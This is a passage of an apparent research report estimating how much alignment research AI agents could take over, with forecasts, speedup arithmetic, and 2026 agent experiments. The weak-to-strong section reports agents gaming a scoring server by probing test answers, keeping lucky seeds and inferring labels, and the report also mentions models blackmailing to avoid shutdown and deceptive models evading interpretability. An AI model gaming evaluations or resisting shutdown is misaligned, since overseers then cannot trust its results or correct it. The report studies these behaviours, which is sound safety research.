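The labour in Greenblatt's formula is serial, so a gain of ten means everyone thinks, writes, codes and holds meetings ten times as fast. Ten times as many researchers at normal speed would be a parallel gain, which Redwood Research considers much less useful. A larger group duplicates some work and has to coordinate, and extra people can't start a step that depends on an unfinished result. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising total research effort to a power, λ, of at most one. If λ were 0.5, ten times the effort would yield 3.2 times the progress.

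AI offers both parallel and serial gains. A laboratory can run many copies of an agent, and each copy can write code faster than a person. But a three-day training run still takes three days when an agent starts it. The share of work delegated doesn't show how much of the gain is serial. This is one reason Greenblatt regards AI doing 90 percent of the work as "way less useful" than a tenfold serial speedup.

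*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues for expecting large gains from fast AI researchers by imagining laboratories with the same total compute as today's but fewer researchers and less time. Anyone who expects such a laboratory to make much less progress should, by the same reasoning, expect many fast automated researchers to make much more. The argument is weaker than it looks, because losing labour can hurt more than a proportional gain helps. With an elasticity of 0.7 and Greenblatt's weights, cutting labour to a tenth would make progress about 4.6 times slower, while raising it tenfold would make it only 2.7 times faster.

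*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a related disagreement about whether AI's work adds to people's work or multiplies it. On the additive view, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, no matter who does it. If AI will soon do nine units of research for every one that people do, human research today hardly matters, and people should concentrate on getting good work out of future systems. On the multiplicative view, people direct the AI and judge its results, so output depends on their understanding multiplied by the AI's effort. Whatever a researcher learns now could then be worth ten times as much later.

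One commenter objects that knowledge of the subject will not be the bottleneck for long. He expects safety to limit the use of AI more, since a laboratory that can't oversee a powerful model can't deploy it, so he would work on methods of oversight. The two views differ on which human contribution will be scarce, but in both, people still supply something that AI cannot replace. The multiplicative model is therefore the better description for as long as people choose the directions and judge the results. The additive model fits better once AI can carry out whole projects, from choosing the question to reaching the conclusion.

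### Keeping pace with capabilities research

Even a large speedup may not be enough if research on AI capabilities speeds up as well. Suppose that, without AI's help, alignment researchers would need eight years to learn how to align a system that capabilities researchers would build in four. If AI makes both groups ten times as fast, the alignment work takes almost ten months and the system arrives after about five. The alignment work is then half finished when the system arrives, as it would have been without AI. To finish in time, alignment research has to speed up at least twice as much as capabilities research does.

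Alignment research can speed up and still fall further behind capabilities research. If an AI instantly does half of the alignment work and nine tenths of the capabilities work, the alignment work takes four years, but the system still arrives after five months. Only a tenth of the alignment work is complete by then, even though it is going twice as fast as before.

An equal speedup also leaves less time for everything that AI does not accelerate. In the example, governments would have five months to prepare for the new system instead of four years. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot make elections happen before the dates a constitution sets.

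Alignment may still gain somewhat more than capabilities. Greenblatt estimates that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from using more compute in training, which faster researchers do little to change. By his formula, a tenfold gain in labour makes algorithmic progress 3.5 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 2.7 times as fast. If alignment research needs experiments to the same degree as algorithmic research, its pace would rise about 30 percent relative to capabilities, well short of the doubling in the example. Leike told Filan that large training runs take a few months, so alignment could also gain if a laboratory spent that time using its new automated researcher on alignment, before that researcher's improvements produced a stronger model.

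Capabilities research may be easier to delegate than alignment research. Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI research is "pretty verifiable" and that AI systems can work at it step by step, improving their scores on various metrics. Capabilities research also benefits directly from the feedback loop that Carlsmith describes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop would keep accelerating, without more staff or compute, if each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising. Alignment researchers can use the better models too, but each new generation may bring new problems for them to solve.

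Greenblatt's median expectation is that once AI roughly matches the top human experts in AI research, four or five years' worth of AI progress could happen in a single year. Alignment research would have to become four or five times as fast just to keep pace. By Amdahl's law, that requires delegating 75 to 80 percent of the work if AI does its share instantly, and 83 to 89 percent if AI is ten times as fast as people. Delegating half would be too little in either case. Delegating 90 percent would be just enough if AI is ten times as fast, provided that compute did not hold the work back.

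## Estimates and forecasts that have been published

In 2022, McKenzie found no consensus on how much automation could speed up alignment research, and he wished he had asked each researcher whose views he collected for a number. Nate Soares accepted that code-completion tools already made experiments faster, but thought most of the difficulty lay elsewhere. Ethan Perez wanted to automate the research, and doubted that an AI clever enough to help would have to be misaligned. They could have agreed that AI would soon do half the hours of research and still disagreed about how much that would help, because Soares did not think those hours were the ones that mattered.

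Few of the numbers published since then are estimates of the share of research that could be delegated. Most are counts of AI researchers, speedups or dates. Amdahl's law gives a rough way to convert a speedup into a share. To make research U times as fast, AI must take over at least 1 − 1/U of the hours, even if it does them instantly, so a threefold speedup needs a share of at least two-thirds. These conversions are guesses, because a smaller share would be enough if researchers could replace slow human work with quick AI work.

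### Counts of AI researchers

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calculated how much alignment research a cautious group of AI developers could do if it had a lead of a few months over its competitors. In his scenario, the group keeps its lead until better models would create a significant risk of AI taking over, then stops improving its models and uses all its chips for alignment research.

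Finnveden assumed that the leading group had trained its model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. Copies running on the same chips would write about 20 million tokens (word fragments) per second. He also assumed that each simulated researcher would run ten parallel streams of text at 50 tokens per second each, and that 100 tokens would safely achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's work. Each simulated researcher would then think five times as fast as a person and, by working 24 hours a day instead of eight, do 15 months of work in a month. Finnveden concluded that every month of lead was worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months.

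His assumptions actually give about 40,000 researchers, because each one uses 500 tokens per second. He seems to have divided by the fifteenfold speed, which includes the longer working day, instead of the fivefold speed. The corrected total is 50,000 person-years for each month of lead, a thousand times the work that the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety do in a month.

Finnveden said he had "more-or-less made up" the figure of 100 tokens. If the true figure were 1,000, the group would still get a hundred times the field's present output. His other caveats are more serious. People might be too slow or too few to supervise the work, someone might steal the model, and the group might have to share its technology. Even if a model were safe, people might not be confident enough of that to use it. He also called it unrealistic to treat AI as a replacement for whole researchers, since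 some tasks would be much harder to automate than others.

That last caveat could greatly reduce the result. Counting the AI systems as thousands of complete researchers means assuming that all of the work can be delegated. If people still had to do a tenth of every project, 600 of them could do at most as much work as 6,000 unaided researchers, however many copies of the model were available.

Finnveden also assumed that the group would redirect everything to alignment once it stopped. A small episode at OpenAI suggests that this would take a deliberate decision. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, without calling a general pause. In the week that followed, it recorded a 59 percent fall in the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, but work on other models made up for about 85 percent of that fall.

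Cirstea (2023) wrote in *How promising is automating alignment research?* that automation, if it succeeded, could produce the equivalent of millions of person-years of alignment research within a couple of months. Today's field does about 100 person-years in that time, so even one million would be a 10,000-fold increase and would require delegating 99.99 percent of the work. Cirstea gave no probability of success. His example was OpenAI's superalignment plan, and OpenAI dissolved the team behind it in 2024.

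Ajeya Cotra, who had led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in technical AI safety, was more worried about how companies would use AI labour. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, she suggested that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety. That is 0.1 percent of the company's AI labour, but the share of safety work delegated to AI could be much larger. If the company also had 50 human safety researchers, and each AI worker did as much as a person, AI would do two thirds of its safety work. Cotra used the figure to illustrate what she thinks is the most likely way for the plan to use AI for safety research to fail. She is fairly optimistic about the plan, provided that at least six months or a year pass between AI becoming very useful for safety research and becoming uncontrollable.

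### Speedups

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* raises its author's earlier estimate of how much AI could speed up work on parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a neural network into parts that people can interpret. The author's team spent most of its time trying a method on toy models with many different settings, studying the charts, adjusting something and starting again. The author thought fleets of agents could do much of this. Even if AI models stopped improving, the author estimated, six to twelve months of work on better tools could make the research three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Somewhat better models that were still safe could make it ten times as fast.

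Two months later, the author lowered the estimated speedup from better tools to between 1.5 and 2 times, which reduced the estimated delegated share from between 67 and 80 percent to between 33 and 50 percent. The AI had not become worse, but the team had moved from toy models to real ones, so a run took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the results were harder to interpret. The author admitted to having generalised too far from the earlier stage. Applying one team's speedup to the whole field carries the same risk.

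Other forecasts cover AI research in general. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to make it three times as fast by 2029. According to *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, experts in the field said 20 percent and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, said 8 percent. Both figures now look low. Kwa estimates that Anthropic's staff were 2.5 times as productive in the second quarter of 2026, which by Greenblatt's formula corresponds to progress about 1.7 times as fast, with more than two years left in the forecast period.

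*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* also makes its own forecast about which research will speed up first, but not when. The author scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make a tenfold speedup easier, such as short tasks and little dependence on computing power. The scores combine the author's own judgement with ratings from three AI models. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21, and alignment theory scored lowest of the ten areas. The author therefore expects most capabilities research to become ten times as fast before safety research does.

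The result depends heavily on the quality of feedback, meaning how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. With the author's weights, this factor accounts for 1.18 of the 1.24 points between the two averages. The remaining factors nearly cancel out, because safety research needs less computing power but offers companies less profit and suffers more if AI systems are scheming. Someone who thinks safety researchers will find good measures of success has little reason to accept the predicted order. The author spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly.

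### Dates for an automated researcher

In October 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reported that OpenAI aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first target, by its own measurements, and gave March 2028 as the date for the second. The later system would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). These dates are targets, and a company has reasons to choose ambitious ones. The deadline for OpenAI's superalignment team was mid-2027, about eight months before the company now expects to have even the automated researcher.

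Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt expects it to take longer. In 2025 he put the chance of automating AI research at 25 percent within four years and 50 percent within eight, or by about 2033. In August 2026 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031. He thought AI systems could already match mediocre machine learning researchers, but that mediocre research was not very helpful. Cotra expects that in the early 2030s AI will outdo the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer.

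None of these dates is specifically for alignment research. An essay on which safety problems to hand over to AI gives a date of about 2031 for replacing alignment researchers. It uses a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI can replace all the programmers on a project to build human-level AI once its time horizon reaches 130 years of work, about 50 times the length of those programmers' average task. The essay assumes that replacing alignment researchers takes the same horizon, which its author calls naive. Partial automation could come much earlier in areas where people can split the work into tasks of a few hours.

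Africa made a more detailed forecast in March 2026, with separate predictions for different kinds of work. He expected AI to take over nearly all clearly specified technical work in alignment within six to twelve months. For formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question, he expected AI to make people perhaps twice as fast. He expected people to keep making the judgements about which directions to pursue for at least 18 months.

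The first prediction, whose deadline is March 2027, had not come true after six months. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully since the spring. The prediction about judgement has held up so far, at least at OpenAI, where people still set the priorities and high-level planning is a tiny part of what agents write.

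Africa also projected that if time horizons doubled every 129 days, they would reach four or five days by April 2027, and AI could then do open-ended experimental work but not a whole cycle of research. If they doubled every 90 days, researchers would mostly be managing AI systems by mid-2027. He counts 24-hour days, so "four or five days" is about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

### Surveys and polls

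No published survey appears to have asked alignment researchers what share of their work AI could do. In 2026, CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning) polled a panel of 14 researchers and the readers of an online forum. The readers cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements about subjects such as animal suffering, AI consciousness and the future of benchmarks.

Of the readers who voted on the statement, 84 percent agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that examine a model's internal workings. If they are right, it will be harder to confirm that an AI system is safe to use for research. The panel was much less sure, averaging 0.4 on a scale from −5 to 5. Neither group represents the field well. One commenter counted about five panellists who work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and CaML agreed that the panel leaned towards such concerns.

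In a survey from the time of GPT-3, alignment researchers described their tools and working habits. More recently, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Anthropic's 2025 staff survey was closer to this report's question, but its respondents were engineers and researchers of all kinds, and its questions were about the present.

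### Where the disagreement comes from

The table converts the dated forecasts into shares of work delegated. Except for the one for the threefold speedup, the shares below 100 percent are based on the 100-hour sycophancy project and depend on guesses about which parts of that project each forecast includes.

| Forecast | Date | Rough delegated share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research intern | September 2026 | up to 50% | Coding and running experiments |
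| Africa, specified technical work | September 2026 to March 2027 | 60–90% | Coding, experiments and analysis, with or without reading and writing |
| OpenAI, automated researcher | March 2028 | 95% | Everything except judging the result |
| Clark, 60% likely | End of 2028 | 100% | No human involvement |
| Threefold speedup, 8% or 20% likely | 2029 | 67–86% | Amdahl's law, without and with Greenblatt's allowance for computing power |
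| Greenblatt | 2030 or 2031 | 100% | Full automation |
| AI Futures Project's model, applied to alignment | About 2031 | 100% | Replacing alignment researchers |

Some of the apparent disagreement between the forecasts disappears once they are in the same unit. Africa's forecast implies that AI could be doing well over half the hours of an experimental project by early 2027, although he sounds more sceptical than OpenAI because he emphasises what AI will not do. His 18 months for human judgement end six months before OpenAI's deadline, so both forecasts could be right. His forecast would probably give a lower share for a theorist, who spends most of her time on formalisation. AI could make her twice as fast at that by taking over only about half of those hours, provided it does its part almost instantly.

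One person can also give very different probabilities depending on what counts as success. A commenter on the essay about handing over safety problems gave a 93 percent probability that people would hand over enough alignment work to make it worth studying how. The same commenter gave only a 14 percent probability that this would be sufficient for a good future if people did not solve the main problems themselves. These are one person's guesses, but because the same person made both, the gap between them cannot come from different beliefs about AI. Soares's view is similar, in that AI systems might do a large share of the hours of alignment work but contribute very little of its value.

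Clark gave a 60 percent chance that AI research would be done without any people by the end of 2028, while the superforecasters gave an 8 percent chance of a threefold speedup by 2029. Full automation should bring at least a threefold speedup unless computing power holds it back severely, so Clark gave the harder achievement a far higher probability. Different readings can't explain the whole gap, so he and the superforecasters must also disagree about how fast AI will improve or how much computing power limits research.

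The dates for full automation also depend heavily on how fast time horizons double. Starting from the 14.5 hours that Africa used for March 2026, AI's time horizon must double about 14 times to reach 130 working years of 2,000 hours each. If it doubles every 129 days, it reaches that length in March 2031, which matches the date from the AI Futures Project's model. With Africa's faster doubling time of 90 days, the date is autumn 2029, and with his slower one of 210 days, it is spring 2034. The length of the required horizon matters less. Requiring 13 working years instead of 130 would make the March 2031 date only about 14 months earlier.

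## Which kinds of alignment work are easiest and hardest to delegate

An AI system may do one week-long task well and fail at another, and people may not be able to tell which one it failed. For example, it is much harder to check whether a test for deception detects deception than to check whether a training script runs. Forecasts based on time horizons don't account for this, because they treat tasks of the same length as equally hard to delegate.

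### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In November 2024, Leike called these two kinds of task crisp and fuzzy in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis and colleagues treat them as the ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

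Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise one reliably. On hard-to-supervise tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it, and they changed their minds only after experiments and a new theory.

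Capabilities researchers regularly find out whether their ideas work, because they can train a model, run a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment researchers most want to know how a powerful system would behave when it could do serious harm, but they can't safely test this directly. They rely instead on proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker systems. They then have to judge how much the proxies reveal about the real case, and that judgement is imprecise even when the experiment gives a clear result.

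*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient is more informative than testing it in a petri dish, but it could kill the patient. A company that wants an AI to make money can start it on a virtual trading account, then give it a real one, and eventually let it run a business. Each stage is riskier than the last, but the company can learn from all of them. Griffin worries that alignment has no feedback that is both reasonably direct and reasonably safe. It matters a lot whether AI improves gradually, because gradual improvement makes lessons from one model more likely to hold for the next.

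Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is more hopeful, because researchers can already measure progress in several areas. For instance, when a weak model teaches a stronger one, they can calculate how much of the performance gap between the two a training method closes. In automated auditing, one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the transcript. Leike grants that this is alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand what the models produce. He also reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although it devoted much of that year's oversight research to them.

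Crisp tasks can contain fuzzy decisions too. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic situation, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. Bowkis's co-author Jacob Pfau objected in a comment on Leike's essay that such decisions run through the whole research process, so double-checking them all is impractical. Leike replied that most of them don't matter much. That is probably true of choices like how to plot a chart, but a small slip can sometimes ruin an experiment. For example, if an agent names a file "scheming_test", the model may detect that it is being tested.

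Benchmark scores probably overstate how well AI does fuzzy work. *benchmarking real work* points out that tasks that can be graded automatically are also good to train on, so benchmarks contain too many of the tasks that models do best. Its evidence that models do worse when people grade the work is anecdotal.

### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

In November 2026 Cotton-Barratt divided alignment work into three kinds:

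- Empirical research designs and runs experiments, given some notion of what the researchers are aiming for.
- Conceptual research works out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- Direct alignment work makes particular AI systems more aligned, for instance by checking their training data or monitoring them during training.

He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering. Empirical research needs nearly the same abilities as capabilities research, so he expects AI to take it over without special effort from alignment researchers. He would rather they developed benchmarks and other measures for the AI to improve on, which he counts as conceptual research.

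The delegated share falls considerably if the researcher has to design the benchmark. The 100-hour sycophancy project assumed that a good test of sycophancy already existed. Suppose the researcher first had to spend 25 hours designing one. If AI did everything except design the test, choose the question and judge the result, it would do 90 of the 125 hours, or 72 percent instead of 90 percent. The maximum speedup would fall from 10 times to about 3.6 times.

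Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In some fields they can measure progress with a number, such as a benchmark score. In normal science they also have to interpret experiments, but more experiments or mathematics can usually settle disagreements. In what he calls conceptual research, experiments and mathematics don't help much, and people have to rely on thinking and argument. He considers most empirical alignment research comparable to biology or physics, where people have a good record of recognising sound work. He thinks some alignment research, such as identifying new threats and assembling the overall case that a system is safe, is more like philosophy or predicting the future, where their record is much weaker.

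The two divisions classify some work differently. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test it. Benchmark design could fit either of his categories. A researcher can compare a sycophancy benchmark with cases in which people agree that a model is flattering them, but has no such cases for a benchmark meant to show whether a superhuman system would seize power. Carlsmith's division is therefore the better guide to what people can safely delegate, while Cotton-Barratt's shows more clearly what people will still have to contribute once experiments are easy to run.

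### What makes a problem easy to hand over

Africa lists five properties that help AI take over a task: easy verification, a clear specification, fast feedback, plenty of training data and few fields of knowledge to combine. These properties often occur together. Easy verification matters most, because people can use it both to reject bad results and to train the AI to produce better ones.

A problem is also easier to delegate if it breaks into pieces that would each take a person only a few hours. If the pieces don't depend on one another, a laboratory can put hundreds of agents on them at once. A problem can have just one of these advantages. For example, many agents can build training environments in parallel even if each environment takes a long time.

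Training data may be harder to get. Alignment is a young field, and a 2022 estimate put its research literature at only about 100 million tokens, little of which consists of clear and correct solutions to problems. Leike thinks laboratories could collect more data from their own alignment researchers, which would help an AI reach their level but not necessarily exceed it.

The table gives rough ratings for five areas of alignment research on four of these tests. Each area contains easier and harder work.

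| Area | Cheap to verify | Short problems | Parallel work | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Yes, when it finds a failure | Yes | Yes | Plenty |
| Training fixes | Yes, if a good benchmark exists | Mostly | Yes | Plenty |
| Interpretability | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Some |
| Scalable oversight | Only where answers are known | Some | Partly | Some |
| Theory of agency | Proofs only | Few | Little | Little |

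Red-teaming, the search for situations in which a model misbehaves, is among the easiest work to delegate because each attempt is short and a success is usually obvious. According to Leike, by January 2026 Claude was already carrying out automated audits and doing most of the transcript reading at Anthropic. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the agent may have looked in the wrong places.

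Training fixes, which change a model's training to remove a known fault, are easy to delegate as long as the benchmark measures both the fault and the fix's side effects. Leike's team used new training data to tackle agentic misalignment, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and he says this behavior fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. In August, Anthropic showed that AI agents can search for such fixes themselves. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cautions that a fix may damage abilities that nobody measured, or may not survive further training on other tasks.

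Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, offers many short experiments that can run in parallel, but its results can easily look better than they are. A method might explain 40 to 60 percent of some behaviour and yield interesting charts, while the part that matters for safety only becomes visible at 99 percent. Many new researchers entered the field a few years ago and made this mistake until their colleagues' criticism corrected it. A laboratory with thousands of AI agents could repeat it on a much larger scale.

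Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge well alone, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Researchers can test a method on questions with known answers, but they need it for questions that nobody can yet answer. Progress can be slow even on the testable part. Africa notes that Google DeepMind's work on debate ran into many unexpected problems despite a very strong team and access to automation. For example, the AI juries made the same mistakes as one another, and the team needed new benchmarks and datasets.

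The theory of agency concerns what it means for a system to have goals and how a very capable one would pursue them. AI can help with proofs, which have clear standards of correctness, but it is hard to check whether the definitions capture the right thing. Much of the field also depends on a few central problems that nobody knows how to divide into smaller ones, so adding AI agents would achieve less than in red-teaming.

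### The dispute over research judgement

Africa believes the main bottleneck in alignment research is formulating precise questions and choosing directions. He says three of the five research agendas he considered had not found the right precise questions. AI can suggest twenty ways to define a vague worry, but in his view a person still has to recognise which definition captures it.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report the opposite shortage, with more promising directions than people to pursue them. Leike reported the same in 2022. Both accounts could be accurate for different kinds of team. A team using weak models to supervise strong ones can keep many engineers busy once it has a way to score the results, while a team studying what deception is may not know which experiment to run. How much work AI can take over then depends on which kind of team is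 typical of the field.

John Wentworth argued more generally in 2022 that people have to understand a research bottleneck before they can usefully automate it. He imagined a thermometer that copied a person by touching things and reporting in words how hot they felt. It would be far less useful than a real thermometer, which depends on the discovery that a single number predicts how objects will affect one another. He was therefore wary of starting with a language model and looking for parts of research to apply it to.

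AI agents have since learned to write most of the research code at leading laboratories without anyone first producing a theory of programming, which counts against the strong form of Wentworth's claim. But developers could train and test these agents by checking whether their code worked, and no comparable test exists for whether a definition of deception is good. His argument is more convincing for conceptual work, where someone may have to find the right thing to measure before AI can make much progress.

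Other critics doubt that conceptual work is a separate category. Steven Byrnes argued in response to Carlsmith that good scientists in ordinary fields often work out the truth early, from hints and from how well an idea fits with everything else they know, and that experiments then convince the other scientists. In fields without decisive experiments, he argued, bad ideas can survive indefinitely. He would drop Carlsmith's categories and speak only of progress that is easier or harder to verify.

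Another commenter gave an example from biology. Two experiments produced different estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating them would not have helped, because both results were reproducible. According to the commenter, one experiment rested on a false assumption and had instead measured how quickly the chemical cleared from the gap between cells. Noticing this took conceptual thinking, although the work was plainly empirical.

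Carlsmith agreed that normal science requires such thinking and concluded that companies will have commercial reasons to make AI good at it. His category concerns how people can check an idea once somebody has had it, and biologists could test this one. The commenter answered that people can check an AI's claim that a paper is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought capabilities research would face the same difficulty, since nobody can be sure that an AI has suggested the best available design. His reply is fair as a point about the pace of automation but less reassuring about safety, because an overlooked design only leaves a company with a somewhat worse system, while an overlooked flaw in a safety argument could be catastrophic.

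Leike suggests extending his 2022 idea of generating many proposals and keeping the best. If AI has poor taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running, it could run a great many experiments and replicate the most interesting findings several times. He also says his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their alignment research time on decisions about taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) set eight tasks in AI research, including one on making models resist adversarial prompts. The AI being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming in every run. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The experts had to design their experiments without AI help. Among leading models, this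 efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

These results weaken Africa's case that people will keep their advantage in judgement until at least September 2027. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, attached a score to each and deliberately made the results quick to verify. Under those conditions, Leike's substitution of computing power for taste clearly works, since a researcher with half the taste can reach the same score with twice the computing power.

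In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments of their own, and other AI agents then tried to run every one. Three AI auditors and two AI judges of novelty rated 194 of them, or 47 percent, as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models ranked their proposals in advance, and their first choice was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been. But Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the experiment the model had written down first.

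This fits Leike's strategy fairly well, because the agents had plenty of worthwhile ideas and each trial took no more than 45 minutes on a single chip. The filtering is weaker, because the ratings came from AI models and nobody knows how well they would match the judgement of good researchers. Without a trustworthy score, a laboratory that runs a thousand experiments can't simply keep the best, and people have to interpret all the results.

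### What half and nine tenths would require

The coding and experiments that make up half of the sycophancy project are mostly crisp tasks. The share of the whole field's work that AI could do also depends on how much of that work is experimental. Suppose that before AI, 80 percent of the field's hours went into projects like the sycophancy study and 20 percent into conceptual work, including the design of new tests. This split is invented to illustrate what AI would have to do to reach different levels of delegation. If AI does only the coding, experiments and data analysis in the experimental projects, it does 48 percent of the field's work. If it also does the reading and writing in those projects, it does 72 percent.

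To reach 90 percent, AI would have to do almost all the work in the experimental projects and most of the conceptual work. If it did 95 percent of the work in the experimental projects, for example, it would still need to do 70 percent of the conceptual work. That would include formulating questions and designing measures, which take a lot of effort to verify and have few good examples.

The requirement is lower if Leike's description of how his colleagues spend their time holds for the whole field. If only 5 percent of the hours went into decisions that AI could not be trusted with, AI could do 90 percent of the work without making any of those decisions. But Leike was describing a company with many well-defined experiments to run, and his remark was only about taste, not all fuzzy work. A team whose main task is to find the right question may find it hard to delegate half of its work.

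Progress on the easier work could make the harder work easier to delegate. Carlsmith expects AI that is good at empirical research to help test methods of oversight, study how models behave on unfamiliar tasks and improve interpretability. People could then use those methods to judge conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that they could build an alignment MVP this way without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. If he is right, a laboratory could move from delegating half of its alignment research towards delegating nine tenths by using much of its early AI labour to develop ways of checking research. If the methods fail on conceptual questions, AI could still produce definitions, research plans and safety arguments, but nobody would know whether they were good enough to count as delegated work.

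## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents real alignment problems and measured the results. The agents beat human researchers on problems that a computer could score. When given an open-ended question, they handled the engineering well but produced research that experts rejected.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem by using a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Ideally, the stronger model learns the task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

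This was the problem that Wen and colleagues gave to Anthropic's nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in April 2026. The researchers scored each training method by its "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is what the strong model would score if it trained on correct labels. If the teacher answers 60 percent of test questions correctly and the ceiling is 80 percent, a strong model that reaches 75 percent after training on the teacher's labels has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

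The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Both models were small, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents then recovered 0.97 of it in five days, working a combined 800 hours. Running them cost about $18,000 in model use and computing power, or $22 per hour of agent work.

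The comparison favored the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were adjusting known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test, and 0.97 is probably too high as a measure of how well those methods work in general.

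Performance on tasks the agents had not worked on is a better measure. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline for coding. The second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code. The researchers adjusted the settings for each new task but left the methods unchanged.

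The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, less than the best method, so nobody has reported trying the best one at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the model's own preferences was too crude. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them. One failed attempt isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

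Most of the agents' ideas were simple. One was to train the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, which recovered 0.68 of the gap. A stranger idea was to keep only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model grouped them internally, which recovered 0.75. The researchers could still follow all of these ideas, and understanding and checking them took far less time than thinking of them would have.

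The agents also cheated in ways other than the two shortcuts described earlier. They learned the right answers to the five test questions they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model many times with different random starting values, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next model. On the coding task, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models were more often right. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

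People still chose the problem, built the three sets of tasks, removed patterns that would have given the answers away, and disqualified entries that relied on cheating. They also gave the agents vague starting points, such as using interpretability tools or giving some examples more weight. In a comparison run without these starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the human baseline. But in early trials, agents did worse when people gave more detailed guidance by prescribing a sequence of steps, because the agents rushed into full experiments without first trying an idea in a small test.

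### Fixing ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) had each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, change a small model's training to reduce a known fault. The ten faults included sycophancy, deception, power seeking, revealing private information, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers.

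For each fault, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, search the web, and choose a method.
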